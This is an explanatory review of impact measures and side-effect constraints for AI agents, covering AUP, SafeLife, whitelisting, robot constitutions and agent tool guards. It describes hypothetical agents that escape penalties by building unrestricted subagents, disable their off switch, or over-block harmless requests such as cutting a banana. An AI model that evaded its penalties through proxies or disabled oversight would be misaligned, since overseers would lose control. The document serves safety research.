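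The two better measures still score damage differently. Suppose a room holds 100 vases, each whole or broken, and nothing else in it can change. With γ at 1, breaking one vase makes half of the room's possible states unreachable, so relative reachability gives a d of 0.5. Breaking a second vase halves the reachable states again and raises d to 0.75. Breaking all 100 raises d almost to 1, which is only about twice the value for one vase. Attainable utility with one auxiliary reward per vase, worth 1 while that vase is whole, would give 0.01 for one broken vase and 1 for 100. This score is proportional to the number of broken vases only because somebody chose one auxiliary reward per vase.

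### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, so a world with a billion states would need about 10^18 comparisons. Attainable utility needs only a prediction for each auxiliary reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used attainable utility in worlds with billions of states.

The worlds come from SafeLife, a public test that *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It can also disturb a moving pattern just by coming close, because no cell comes to life or dies in the eight squares around it. The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones.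 Green cells don't affect its reward, but the test gives a separate score for how far their final positions differ from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to that score.

The penalty for an action compares what the agent could achieve after taking it with what it could achieve after doing nothing:

penalty = λ × average over auxiliary rewards of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

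Q(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s.

Training ran for five million steps on most tasks. For the first 100,000, the agent moved at random while a program recorded what it saw. A neural network learned to compress each picture into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward regardless of what it represented. Over the next million steps, a second network learned to predict Q. For the remaining 3.9 million, the agent learned its task with the penalty on, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Nothing in this procedure identified the green cells as worth protecting.

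| Task | Side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Making the agent safer didn't reduce its reward on three of the four tasks, although *SafeLife 1.0* had raised the expectation that it would, according to Turner and colleagues. They suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn faster, and note that the trade-off may still hold for an agent that has learned its task perfectly.

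They also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. On the three tasks where little changes without the agent, this penalty protected green cells about as well as AUP or better, but the agent earned less reward. On the task with random new cells, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. AUP mainly helped by letting the agent do its task, since moving a crate that the agent can move back barely changes what it could achieve.

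These results support a fairly narrow claim. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same worlds used for training, usually eight at a time, and damage tended to rise as the number of worlds increased. In separate runs on the first task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one made the results worse. Earlier tests on small grids had found the opposite, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

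### Later versions of the penalty

Researchers have since changed the measure more often than they have scaled it up. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), also tested in SafeLife, works with any side-effect measure, so the designer must still choose one. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only changes for the worse, which requires a way to judge which changes are worse.

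For language-model agents, most work on side effects consists of tests, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes. The AUP formula has reappeared in a different role. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply it when an agent chooses among candidate actions, and replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers:

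penalty = λ × sum over overseers of |score of the action − score of a cautious fallback|

An overseer can be a smaller model or a hand-written check. The formula only requires that its score for an action differ from its score for the fallback when something is wrong. Using overseers avoids learning Q for every auxiliary reward, but an overseer that checks for unsafe code already relies on a standard of what is unsafe. The penalty is still calculated as in AUP, but its inputs are no longer value-free.

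### Toxic waste and welcome surprises

Lindner and colleagues use the example of a chemical plant to show how a value-free measure can make an agent's behaviour worse. The agent earns reward for production, and the penalty is proportional to the mass of waste the plant releases. Several reactions make the same product but release different waste.

Suppose two reactions each earn 100 points, but one releases 10 kilograms of poison and the other releases 30 kilograms of oxygen. If the penalty is λ points per kilogram, the agent scores 100 − 10λ with the poison and 100 − 30λ with the oxygen, so the poison scores higher for any positive λ. If λ is above 10, both scores are negative and the agent shuts the plant down. Without the penalty, the agent would be indifferent between the reactions, so the penalty is its only reason to prefer the poison.

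Mass is a crude measure, and a measure of lost options could do better if the poison interfered with something the agent might later want to do. Lindner and colleagues note that a designer could also choose auxiliary rewards that reflect which kinds of waste matter. But the designer would have to get those rewards right in every state the plant might reach, which is the problem the penalty was meant to avoid.

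The same measure also discourages unexpected benefits. If the plant's agent found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, Lindner and colleagues would want it to do so, but the penalty treats cleaner air like any other deviation. Penalizing only lost options would spare some improvements from the penalty, but in gridworld tests of the inaction baseline, loss-only measures let the agent disable its off switch.

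### Cats, pigeons and a vase on the far side of the planet

Option-based measures count the agent's options, so they account for people's interests only where the two overlap. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of both AUP and the future-task method. When a vase breaks, a cleaning robot and the people it works for both lose something. But a delivery robot that runs over a cat may lose little, so an option-based measure could miss the harm.

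In the comments on Vika's post, Turner gives the example of running over ten cats instead of two pigeons, where the right answer depends on human values. A robot that has no use for either animal loses about as many options from one death as from the other. People would disagree with treating the deaths as about equally bad, and they also disagree among themselves. The measure can include the difference only if somebody adds it, for example by weighting the states in which the cats are alive.

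The measure also underestimates damage that is far from the agent. Turner's example is a vase on the other side of the planet, which would never show up in the agent's calculations of what it could achieve. The discount factor shrinks distant goals just as it shrinks delayed damage. At the 0.97 that the SafeLife agents used, a goal 1,000 steps away kept less than a trillionth of its value. Breaking something that far away barely changes d, though its owner may be standing beside it. Turner and colleagues list such distant effects among the limits of their method. An agent that acts through a network can easily cause damage far from anything else it might want to do.

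Raising the discount factor would bring distant objects into the calculation, but it would also bring in every other distant consequence of the agent's actions, including many that nobody minds.

### When every action changes everything

In a chaotic world, a small disturbance grows until it affects almost everything. A penalized agent there either stops acting or has a penalty weight λ too low to prevent real damage, as explained in the discussion of baselines.

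Lindner and colleagues add that this matters most when ordinary actions, such as walking across a room, set off the chaos. If only unusual actions do, such as firing a weapon, little is lost when a penalty blocks them. They also argue that better prediction makes the problem worse. An agent with a poor model of the weather can't predict that its footsteps will alter next year's storms, so its forecast is the same whether or not it walks. An agent with an excellent model predicts the difference and is penalized for every step.

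One answer is to describe the world more coarsely, so that d ignores individual air molecules or customers. Lindner and colleagues doubt this is enough, because changes in the weather are large enough to show up even in a coarse description, and an advanced agent may develop a finer description of its own to predict better.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, compared two ways of changing the weather. A butterfly that alters the weather a year later probably should not count as having a side effect, but an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city should. He asked Krakovna what distinguishes the two cases, other than that people care about one and not the other.

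### Choosing the penalty weight

Tuning λ can't correct these misjudgments, because λ multiplies every deviation by the same number and so leaves their order unchanged. If d is smaller for the poison than for the oxygen, the poison's penalty is smaller at every positive λ.

Even when d ranks changes correctly, the designer still has to choose λ. In the original AUP paper, Turner and two colleagues suggested reading λ as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be wrong, but this doesn't tell the designer which number to use. Lindner and colleagues report a warning from Armstrong and Levinstein that the range of useful values can be very small and hard to find safely. The range can also be empty, as it was with the vase and the omelette.

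In SafeLife, the range of workable penalty weights was narrow on at least one side. AUP worked with a final λ of 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and as the weight rose further, up to 5, it stopped moving altogether. Turner and colleagues raised λ slowly because, if the penalty is severe before the agent has learned how to earn reward, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to do nothing.

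Overman and Bayati count the lack of a principled way to choose λ among AUP's main limitations, and they replace the fixed number with a rule that adjusts it while the agent works:

next λ = current λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the last outcome was, α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If η is 1 and α is 0.05, one clear violation, with a loss of 1, raises λ by 0.95, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one violation, so λ settles only when about one action in twenty is a violation. In tests on software repair and text-based games, the observed rates of bad outcomes were close to the targets.

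This solves the tuning problem for frequent, minor harms. Someone still has to recognise and report each violation, which takes knowledge that a value-free measure doesn't use. The rule also responds to harm only after it has happened, and a long-run average gives little protection when a single failure would be a catastrophe. The guarantee also depends on the fallback being safe, because a high λ only pushes the agent towards that fallback.

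### The subagent problem

Stuart Armstrong found a flaw that no value of λ removes. His post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes an agent that earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how much each action changes the agent's own ability to reach a red button. The parts of a second robot lie beside the agent.

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent can escape the penalty completely. It assembles the second robot, which doesn't change the agent's distance from the red button, so d is zero. It programs that robot to stand still for two turns and then act without restriction. When the agent switches the robot on, d is still zero, because the robot won't be in the way during the single turn that the formula compares. From then on the agent does nothing, which matches the baseline, so it incurs no penalty whatever the second robot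 does.

Rollouts make the trick harder but don't rule it out. The agent can program the robot to preserve the agent's abilities as long as the agent behaves as it does in the simulation, and to act freely otherwise. If the simulation assumes the agent does nothing, the robot can't tell the simulated world from the real one, because the real agent is also doing nothing. The robot then has to respect some limits in the real world too.

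With inaction since the start as the baseline, the outcome depends on which changes d counts. If d counts only gains in ability, the agent is penalized for walking past the red button, because doing so would bring the button within easy reach. But a second robot that ignores the agent's orders can walk past without a penalty, because this doesn't make the agent any more able to press the button. If d counts only losses, the penalty works much better. For instance, the agent can't give its legs to the second robot without a penalty unless the robot stays obedient enough to press the button on request, in which case the agent hasn't really lost the ability to press it.

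If a penalty covers both gains and losses, Armstrong thinks a capable agent could satisfy both sets of limits at once. He compares this to carrying little cash but having a bank card. Your measured cash stays low, but you can get more whenever you want.

d is flawed because it measures what this particular agent could do, so anything that limits the agent's own future actions lowers measured impact, even if the world is no safer. The robot that blocked its own path south was a simpler case. In Armstrong's extreme version, the original agent sits inside a larger machine that is designed to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The agent has gained no ability it would ever use, while the machine can gather any amount of power.

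Armstrong worked this out on paper for small grids with one auxiliary reward, and didn't train an agent to do it. He accepts that a large set of auxiliary rewards would impose many more conditions. But the agent only needs a lower penalty than it would incur by doing the job itself, not necessarily zero.

A measure that counted broken objects wherever they were, whoever broke them, would register the second robot's damage, but it would need a list of the objects that matter. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a proof that covers agents which create other agents. The proof doesn't rest on the penalty alone, because a version of AUP is one of five ranked objectives, which also include deference to people and keeping the off switch within their reach.

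### Shah's conjecture

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has suggested that failures of this kind have a common cause. His conjecture is that no impact measure can have all three of these properties:

- objectivity, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values
- safety, meaning that it prevents every catastrophic plan
- usefulness, meaning that the agent can still do things worth doing.

Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easy to achieve together. A penalty so large that it forbids everything except inaction is objective and safe. Having no penalty is objective and leaves the agent useful. A measure that contained a full account of human values could be safe and useful. Shah doubts that all three can coexist because impact is different from value. Some plans people want would change the world as much as some catastrophes do, so a limit on the amount of change will either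 allow both or block both.

Shah says he hasn't proved this or argued for it strongly enough that everyone should believe it. He wants anyone who proposes an impact measure to explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. His example is designing a robot to care for elderly people. He tentatively claims that AUP either couldn't produce such a design at low impact or would allow a catastrophic plan for some other goal.

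Turner first urged caution about claims of impossibility, because in his two months of work on AUP it had already dealt with several problems that had looked insoluble. He also pointed out that AUP indirectly takes some account of values. People can switch the agent off, so an action they would hate reduces what the agent can expect to achieve. Shah found this somewhat reassuring, but it works only where people can react. If an asteroid were about to wipe everyone out, the agent could know that people wanted it stopped and still be unable to act. Relying more on approval also makes the method less objective.

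Krakovna agrees with Shah on the main point. On AXRP she said that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. She mentioned Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but people may mind a great deal if it is special in some way. She wasn't sure how much she liked the example, but accepted that a measure would need some information about preferences to handle such cases.

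She disagrees with Shah about how much this matters. She thinks a measure can draw on human preferences and still be worth having, because a general rule such as "have little impact" may be easier to capture than everything people want. She is not certain that the rule would be easier to capture. A separate term for impact would also make the agent's reward easier for people to inspect.

### The argument over semantic structure

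In the comments on Krakovna's post, this disagreement becomes a more practical one about how much semantic structure a measure needs, meaning information about what things in the world are, such as people or pigeons. Armstrong began by saying that a pedestrian going from alive to dead is bad, while a pigeon going from the road into the air is fine, so the measure has to distinguish the two. Krakovna replied that this case doesn't require such information, because killing the pedestrian removes far more options than startling the pigeon, so an option-based measure would penalize it more.

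Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar measures, doubted that this approach could be extended very far. He asked about an agent that has to drive over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have very particular views on how those compare, and he didn't believe a designer could reproduce those views by adjusting a few constants in a formula for lost options.

Turner answered by separating two purposes, stopping a very capable agent from seizing power and preventing ordinary damage to things like vases and cats. If the first has a clean solution, he thinks it will need no semantic structure. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a large gain in power should show up even in auxiliary rewards chosen at random. He thinks a measure can also go a long way toward preventing ordinary damage without semantic structure, citing the SafeLife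 results, but he concedes that a full solution would need it. He works on power first because he considers preventing other damage hopeless if a superhuman agent is seeking power.

Holtman agreed that limiting power should take less semantic structure, but he wanted models with at least two players because he thought the desire for power becomes catastrophic when parties with different goals compete in the same world. Turner thought it should be enough for the agent not to gain much power for itself. Armstrong's second robot is the hardest case for this proposal, because the agent that builds it gains almost no power by its own measure. Turner's reply shows that a value-free measure could detect a grab for power by the agent it is attached to, but leaves open what happens when the agent arranges for something else to hold the power.

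Krakovna then said she had never meant that semantic structure is unnecessary. She would like to use as little as possible, and she thinks an agent might learn what it needs by observing how people have arranged the world, without labelled examples. Holtman replied that this still brings in human knowledge. If the penalty depends on whether the owner presses a "do not like" button, the signal is a single bit, but it draws on everything the owner knows about good and bad outcomes. He said the same of a rule to keep the world close to its current state. Such a rule contains almost no information about people in a toy grid, but a great deal in a real house, because people chose where to put the vase.

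## What do written constraints leave out?

If an impact measure needs some knowledge of what people mind, the most direct way to supply it is to write rules. But a rule covers only the cases it describes, so the designer still has to decide what the agent should do in all the others. Some designs allow anything the rules don't mention, some penalize it, and some have the agent ask a person.

### "Dont-disturb" and "restore"

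In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software agent told to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. To prevent this, they proposed two kinds of rule for a planner, a program that builds a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

A dont-disturb rule names a condition that the agent must not make false. For the disk, the condition is that every file either has a copy on tape or still exists. Any file that meets the condition at the start must still meet it after every action in the plan. The agent does not have to repair earlier breaches. For example, if a rule protects someone's files from being read and one is already readable, the agent can leave it that way. Any set of these rules is therefore consistent, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them.

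The planner checks the rules as it builds the plan. Whenever it considers an action, it compares each effect of the action with each rule and works out when they would conflict. Deleting the file paper.tex conflicts with the tape rule if there is no copy of paper.tex on tape. The planner can respond to a conflict in four ways:

- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner adds it.
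- Confront: if the effect happens only under some condition, the planner makes sure the condition is false when the agent acts.
- Evade: the planner adds a step that removes the conflict, such as copying the file to tape first.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Disavowing doesn't work for paper.tex because the file exists at the start, and confronting doesn't work because deletion removes the file under all conditions. The planner must copy the file first or leave it alone. If no plan satisfies the rule, the agent refuses the request, because dont-disturb rules take priority over the user's orders.

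A restore rule is weaker, since its condition only has to hold again when the plan ends. For example, an agent may decompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards. The user's goal takes priority over restore rules, so the planner first finds a plan for the goal, then adds clean-up steps and gives up on any clean-up it can't achieve. Weld and Etzioni note that this can leave an avoidable mess, because when two actions would both reach the goal, the planner may pick the one whose mess is permanent and discover this too late.

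Both rules use the starting state as their baseline, the same baseline that gave the agent at the sushi belt a reason to interfere. Weld and Etzioni avoided this problem by assuming that the agent is the only cause of change and knows everything about the world at the start. They considered extending the rules so that the agent would also tidy up after other people, but saw that the agent might undo changes those people wanted, or start tidying while they were still working.

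The tape rule doesn't protect the contents of files. An agent can replace a document with an empty one, which frees almost as much disk space as deleting it, and the rule allows this because the file still exists. A designer could add a rule about file contents, but only after thinking of this case.

Some harms are also a matter of degree. Weld and Etzioni point out that making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so what matters is how many are broken. They suggest telling the agent to use as little as possible of anything valuable, but the planner might then have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

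### Whitelisting

Don't-disturb rules list what is forbidden, so the agent may do anything they don't rule out. A 2018 proposal called whitelisting instead lists acceptable changes and penalizes all others. People can build the list from examples, such as videos of agents making acceptable changes.

The agent divides what it sees into objects and keeps a probability for each class an object might belong to. If an object changes class in a way that is not on the list, the agent receives a penalty proportional to how much probability has moved. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that an object is a vase and 10% sure that it is a pile of shards. After the agent bumps into the object, these probabilities become 10% and 90%. A probability of 0.8 has moved from "vase" to "shards", so with a penalty weight of λ the agent loses 0.8λ.

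Each entry on the list has a direction, so a designer can permit mending a vase without permitting breaking one. A symmetric measure of distance would penalize both changes equally.

The proposal included a test on 100 random grids of at most 5 × 5 squares. The agent earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and this reward did not depend on the objects in its way. An ordinary learner broke more than 80 objects, while the whitelisting agent broke almost none. As the simulated object recognition became noisier, the whitelisting agent failed to finish up to about 10 of the 100 grids. The agent was given ready-made objects and classes, so the test shows that the penalty works once an agent can recognise what is around it.

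### What happens to an unlisted change

A list of forbidden changes does not prevent harms that are missing from it. If a cleaning robot's list contains only "do not break vases", the robot may knock over a fish tank. A list of permitted changes containing only "dirty cup to clean cup" would protect the fish tank, but it would also penalize unlisted changes that nobody minds, such as folding a crumpled sheet.

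The whitelisting proposal's claim that an incomplete list leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour holds only for harm that shows up as a change in an object's class. The proposal acknowledges that an agent could pass a powerful magnet over a hard drive without penalty. This would erase the data, but the drive would still be classed as a drive, just as the emptied document is still classed as a file.

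The penalty may also miss damage that happens slowly enough, because the method ignores small shifts in probability as noise. Or the agent may start to divide the world into different objects. If it represents a floor as a collection of tiles, breaking up the floor no longer counts as changing a floor into tiles. A permitted list is therefore safe by default only for changes that the agent's vocabulary can describe.

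Tool-using agents have the same problem, because the same tool can be used for harmless and harmful actions. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests guards, which are programs that check an agent's proposed action before it runs. Every violation in the test uses a tool that the policy permits. For example, an agent may be allowed to transfer money but propose an amount above the limit. A guard that checked only whether the tool was permitted would therefore miss every violation.

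*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses both kinds of list, attaching permits, requirements and prohibitions to each tool action. It checks, for example, that an order belongs to the logged-in customer. The rules are written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, so developers can prove theorems about the same code that runs during use. Such a proof can show that the code enforces the policy correctly, but not that the policy covers every harm.

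### Repainting tiles and switching traffic lights

A list of permitted changes can become very long. One commenter on whitelisting pointed out that permission to paint any tile requires a separate entry for red to blue, blue to red, red to yellow and so on. Five colours need 20 entries and ten colours need 90. Examples of acceptable behaviour are unlikely to cover every entry, so the agent would have to extend the list by analogy.

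The commenter then asked how an agent that learns to reverse a permitted tile change could avoid doing the same with traffic lights. If the list permits a change from red to green, the agent should not conclude that green to red is equally acceptable. Unlike a tile's colour, which is a matter of taste, a traffic light's colour shows drivers when it is safe to go.

The proposal has a more flexible version that represents each object as a point in a space where similar objects lie close together. It scores an unlisted change by its distance from the nearest listed one:

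penalty = minimum over listed changes of [d(start, listed start) + d(end, listed end)]

In this formula, d is the distance between two points. Suppose the list contains only "red tile to blue tile" and "red light to green light". The penalty for reversing either change is twice the distance between its two colours. If that distance is the same for the tiles and the lights, both reversals receive the same penalty, because the formula doesn't account for what the colours are for.

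Under the proposal, repainting a tile in an unlisted way would still have to carry some penalty, though a smaller one than an unrelated change. This would block some acceptable actions, and the agent would still have no reason to treat the traffic light more carefully than the tile.

### Changes that other people make

The whitelisting penalty depends on what happens to an object, regardless of who causes it. If a visitor breaks a vase, the agent loses points, so it has a reason to interfere. The proposal describes this as a serious unsolved problem. The easiest way for the agent to keep its score might be to lock everything away where nobody can change it.

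One possible fix is to give each type of change a quota equal to the number of times it would have happened without the agent. But this is equivalent to using a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start, so the agent is still penalized for what people do as a result of its work. For example, if it cures sick people who would otherwise have died, anything they later break pushes the number of breakages over the quota. The agent would score best by curing them and then preventing them from doing anything.

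A commenter thought that a whitelisting agent that cured cancer might also offset its work if the whitelist did not include higher life expectancy. A longer list could permit the ordinary consequences of people living longer, but the commenter doubted that designers could list every important long-term consequence of a goal.

### Asking about what is not on the list

An agent can also treat an unlisted change as unknown and ask about it. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe the world as a set of features, such as whether a carpet is clean. The agent may change only the features the user has explicitly permitted. It starts with the best plan that has no side effects, then asks about other features if changing them could allow a better plan.

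People have limited patience, so the agent has to choose its questions well. The method chooses the question that minimizes the largest possible regret. Regret is the difference between the score the agent gets and the score it could have got if it had known all the user's preferences.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot has to turn off a switch. Its best plan without side effects scores 40. Crossing a carpet would raise the score to 48, and moving a box would raise it to 45, but the robot doesn't know whether the user minds either. It can ask one question.

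| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I cross the carpet? | Scores 48, regret 0 | Scores 40, regret up to 5 | 5 |
| May I move the box? | Scores 45, regret up to 3 | Scores 40, regret up to 8 | 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet. If the user says no, it keeps to the plan that scores 40, because it still has no permission to move the box.

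A shorter version of the paper, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), reports that the method found questions faster than a more exhaustive search did, and that these questions were better than those from the best known heuristic. Sometimes the agent has no plan that uses only permitted changes. Zhang, Durfee and Singh designed a method for this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, in which the agent asks as few questions as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one.

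If the agent can ask the user, nobody has to choose a single default for everything unlisted, but the agent can ask only about features in its own description of the world. If that description includes whether a file exists but not what the file contains, the agent will never ask whether it may empty the file. The whitelisting proposal raises a related objection. A user may permit the agent to open an interior door, but the agent still has to work out whether a door slightly ajar counts as open. The number of features also grows quickly as the environment gets more complex, so somebody has to write a very long description before the agent can ask anything.

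### The claim that no list can be complete

Some researchers believe that no set of rules could ever cover every harm. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, tries to prove this with information theory. The argument uses two quantities:

- H(O) is the entropy of harm, or how uncertain one is about whether a situation is harmful before consulting any rules.
- I(O; I) is the mutual information between harm and the rules, or how much the rules reduce that uncertainty.

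Young's theorem is that when the standard of harm lies outside the rules, the information the rules provide about harm, I(O; I), is always less than the total uncertainty about harm, H(O), so some uncertainty always remains. The proof sketch is by contradiction. Because harm is external to the rules, it contains information that they lack. If the rules captured harm perfectly, they would fully determine it, and it would contain no such information.

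The first step assumes the conclusion. Mutual information can equal entropy, and it is lower only when one quantity contains information that the other lacks. Saying that harm contains information missing from the rules is therefore the same as saying that the gap exists. The fact that harm is external doesn't establish this, because a copy can contain everything in an external original.

Suppose, for example, that there are four equally likely situations and people judge two of them harmful, so H(O) is 1 bit. If a designer asks people about all four and writes down their verdicts, the rules also provide 1 bit and the gap is zero, even though the verdicts came from outside. If the designer lists only one of the two harmful situations, the rules provide about 0.31 bits.

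Young also proposes measuring how well aligned a system is by dividing I(O; I) by H(O), where higher is better. But rules that reversed all four verdicts would score a perfect 1, even though an agent that followed them would do harm whenever it could. They would score 1 because anyone who knew about the reversal could recover every correct answer.

Young also argues that because people interpret "harm" differently, its meaning has positive entropy, and so no formal system can guarantee alignment. This doesn't follow either, because the rules in the four-situation example are complete even though the entropy is positive. Disagreement causes a different problem. If half of a group thinks a decision in an emergency ward is harmful and the other half doesn't, no rule can match everyone's verdict, however many situations it covers.

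Young acknowledges that others could challenge the proof's assumptions. Even so, the conclusion may be true of the real world. Whether chemotherapy is harmful or beneficial depends on the patient. People also come to recognise new kinds of harm over time, so a list that was complete when written may become incomplete. These are reasons to expect gaps in an open-ended setting, but only tests can show how large the gaps are, or whether a system with a few tools and a narrow task has any.

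### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

Language models can write far more rules than a person could by hand. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used language models to produce robot constitutions, which are lists of plain-language rules placed at the start of a model's prompt.

The process started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model suggested a dangerous addition to each scene, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A program merged the rules into constitutions, leaving out any that repeated or contradicted an earlier rule.

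To find gaps, the researchers had a model repeatedly invent a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, then amend the rule to cover it. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop a robot surgeon from operating. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

Researchers tested 339 constitutions by having Gemini 1.5 Pro answer the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable, and comparing its answers with people's. In normal mode, the model could use its own judgement. In adversary mode, the researchers prompted it to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution. Google has since replaced the model several times, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

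| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a best score of 84.3%, the average of the two modes for the longest constitution in the table. In normal mode, that constitution scored only about four points higher than no constitution. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model without a constitution had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule.

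In normal mode, a two-line constitution about a good person did slightly better than one with nearly 300,000 characters of rules. The short constitution works because the model already has a good idea of how a good person behaves. In adversary mode, the model's judgement leads it toward the wrong behaviour, so more depends on what the rules spell out, and the long constitution scores almost 20 points higher than the short one. A short rule can appear to cover a great deal when most of that coverage comes from the model's own judgement.

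Amending the rules helped only sometimes. A constitution of 32 generated rules began at 79.1% in normal mode, worse than no rules, and reached 86.7% after five rounds of amendments. It also grew from about 3,000 to 34,000 characters. Asimov's laws fell from 85.1% to 81.5% after ten rounds.

The scores combine missed harm with over-blocking, so they don't show how often the rules failed to cover a harmful instruction. In a live demonstration over a video call, the model over-blocked by refusing to let someone cut a banana with a knife, because of a rule in its constitution about protecting fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a constitution will always leave some cases uncovered and must be used together with common sense.

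### Rules for agents that use tools

Companies that use agents for customer service often already have written policies. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a program that turns such a policy into rules for blocking tool calls. A language model proposes the rules, then a second program, which doesn't use a language model, checks whether each rule can work with the available tools.

Many of the rules that the language model proposed failed the checks. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools needed for logging in. Another rule required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only look things up. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. In the end, 10 of 79 airline rules and 5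 of 53 shop rules remained.

Yu and colleagues tested these rules on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service with written policies. With the rules, the share of calls that changed something and broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of all such calls for the airline agent, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. The airline agent also made fewer calls that changed something, 116 instead of 353, but completed more of its tasks.

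These figures measure how well the rules enforce the policy clauses the researchers encoded as a reference. They don't include harm the policy doesn't cover, so an agent could score perfectly and still do something every customer would object to.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more harm by checking whether an action can be undone. A person writes an ontology, here a structured description of what each tool changes and how another action could reverse or compensate for it. Before the agent changes anything, a program looks for a way to undo the action and scores it from 0 to 1. The program blocks the action if it finds no complete way to undo it or if the score is below 0.80.

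They tested the guard with six fairly small models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ²-bench, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and task type. Average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. On retail tasks it fell for five of the six. The largest drop was for GPT-OSS-120B, from 0.455 to 0.213.

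The guard blocked 1,745 actions. In 910 cases the program found no usable way to undo the action. In another 833 the ontology marked the action as having an effect outside the system, which the guard treats as irreversible. On retail tasks, the blocked actions were mainly returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often have good reason to ask for. Nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the number of blocks doesn't show how much harm the guard prevented.

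A simpler version of the guard casts doubt on how much the ontology's careful descriptions of the tools contributed on these tasks. This version accepted only tools that exactly reverse each other, and the airline ontology contains no such pairs, so the guard refused nearly every change. In separate runs with one model, it still raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full ontology.

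If the ontology omits a way to undo an action, the guard blocks that action even when it is harmless. The guard can also let harm through if the ontology includes a way to undo an action but doesn't mark one of the action's effects as irreversible. For example, an entry for a booking tool might correctly list a second tool that cancels the booking but omit the confirmation email that the booking tool has already sent.

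## How do learned constraints come to hold wrong values?

A program can learn a constraint from examples of what people mind and generalise it to cases nobody wrote down. The constraint will hold wrong values if some of the examples are wrong, or if the program guesses badly about cases that fall between them. A cautious agent can ask about a case the constraint doesn't cover, but it has no reason to ask about a case with a wrong value, because the constraint already gives it an answer.

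Researchers have taken examples for learning constraints from people's interventions, their approvals and corrections, the state in which they left their environment, and moral judgements in text. Each source can lead to a different kind of error, and any of these errors becomes more dangerous when the agent is searching for reward.

### Two wrong labels in a thousand

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A learned constraint mislabels two of the harmful actions as harmless and labels the other 998 actions correctly, so its accuracy is 99.8%.

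The constraint permits 902 actions, including the two harmful ones that were mislabelled. An agent that picked a permitted action at random would do harm about once in 451 choices. But an agent that maximises reward will always pick a harmful action if the two mislabelled actions have the highest rewards of those permitted. Correcting one of the two labels would raise the accuracy to 99.9%, but the agent would still do harm as long as the other mislabelled action has a higher reward than every harmless one.

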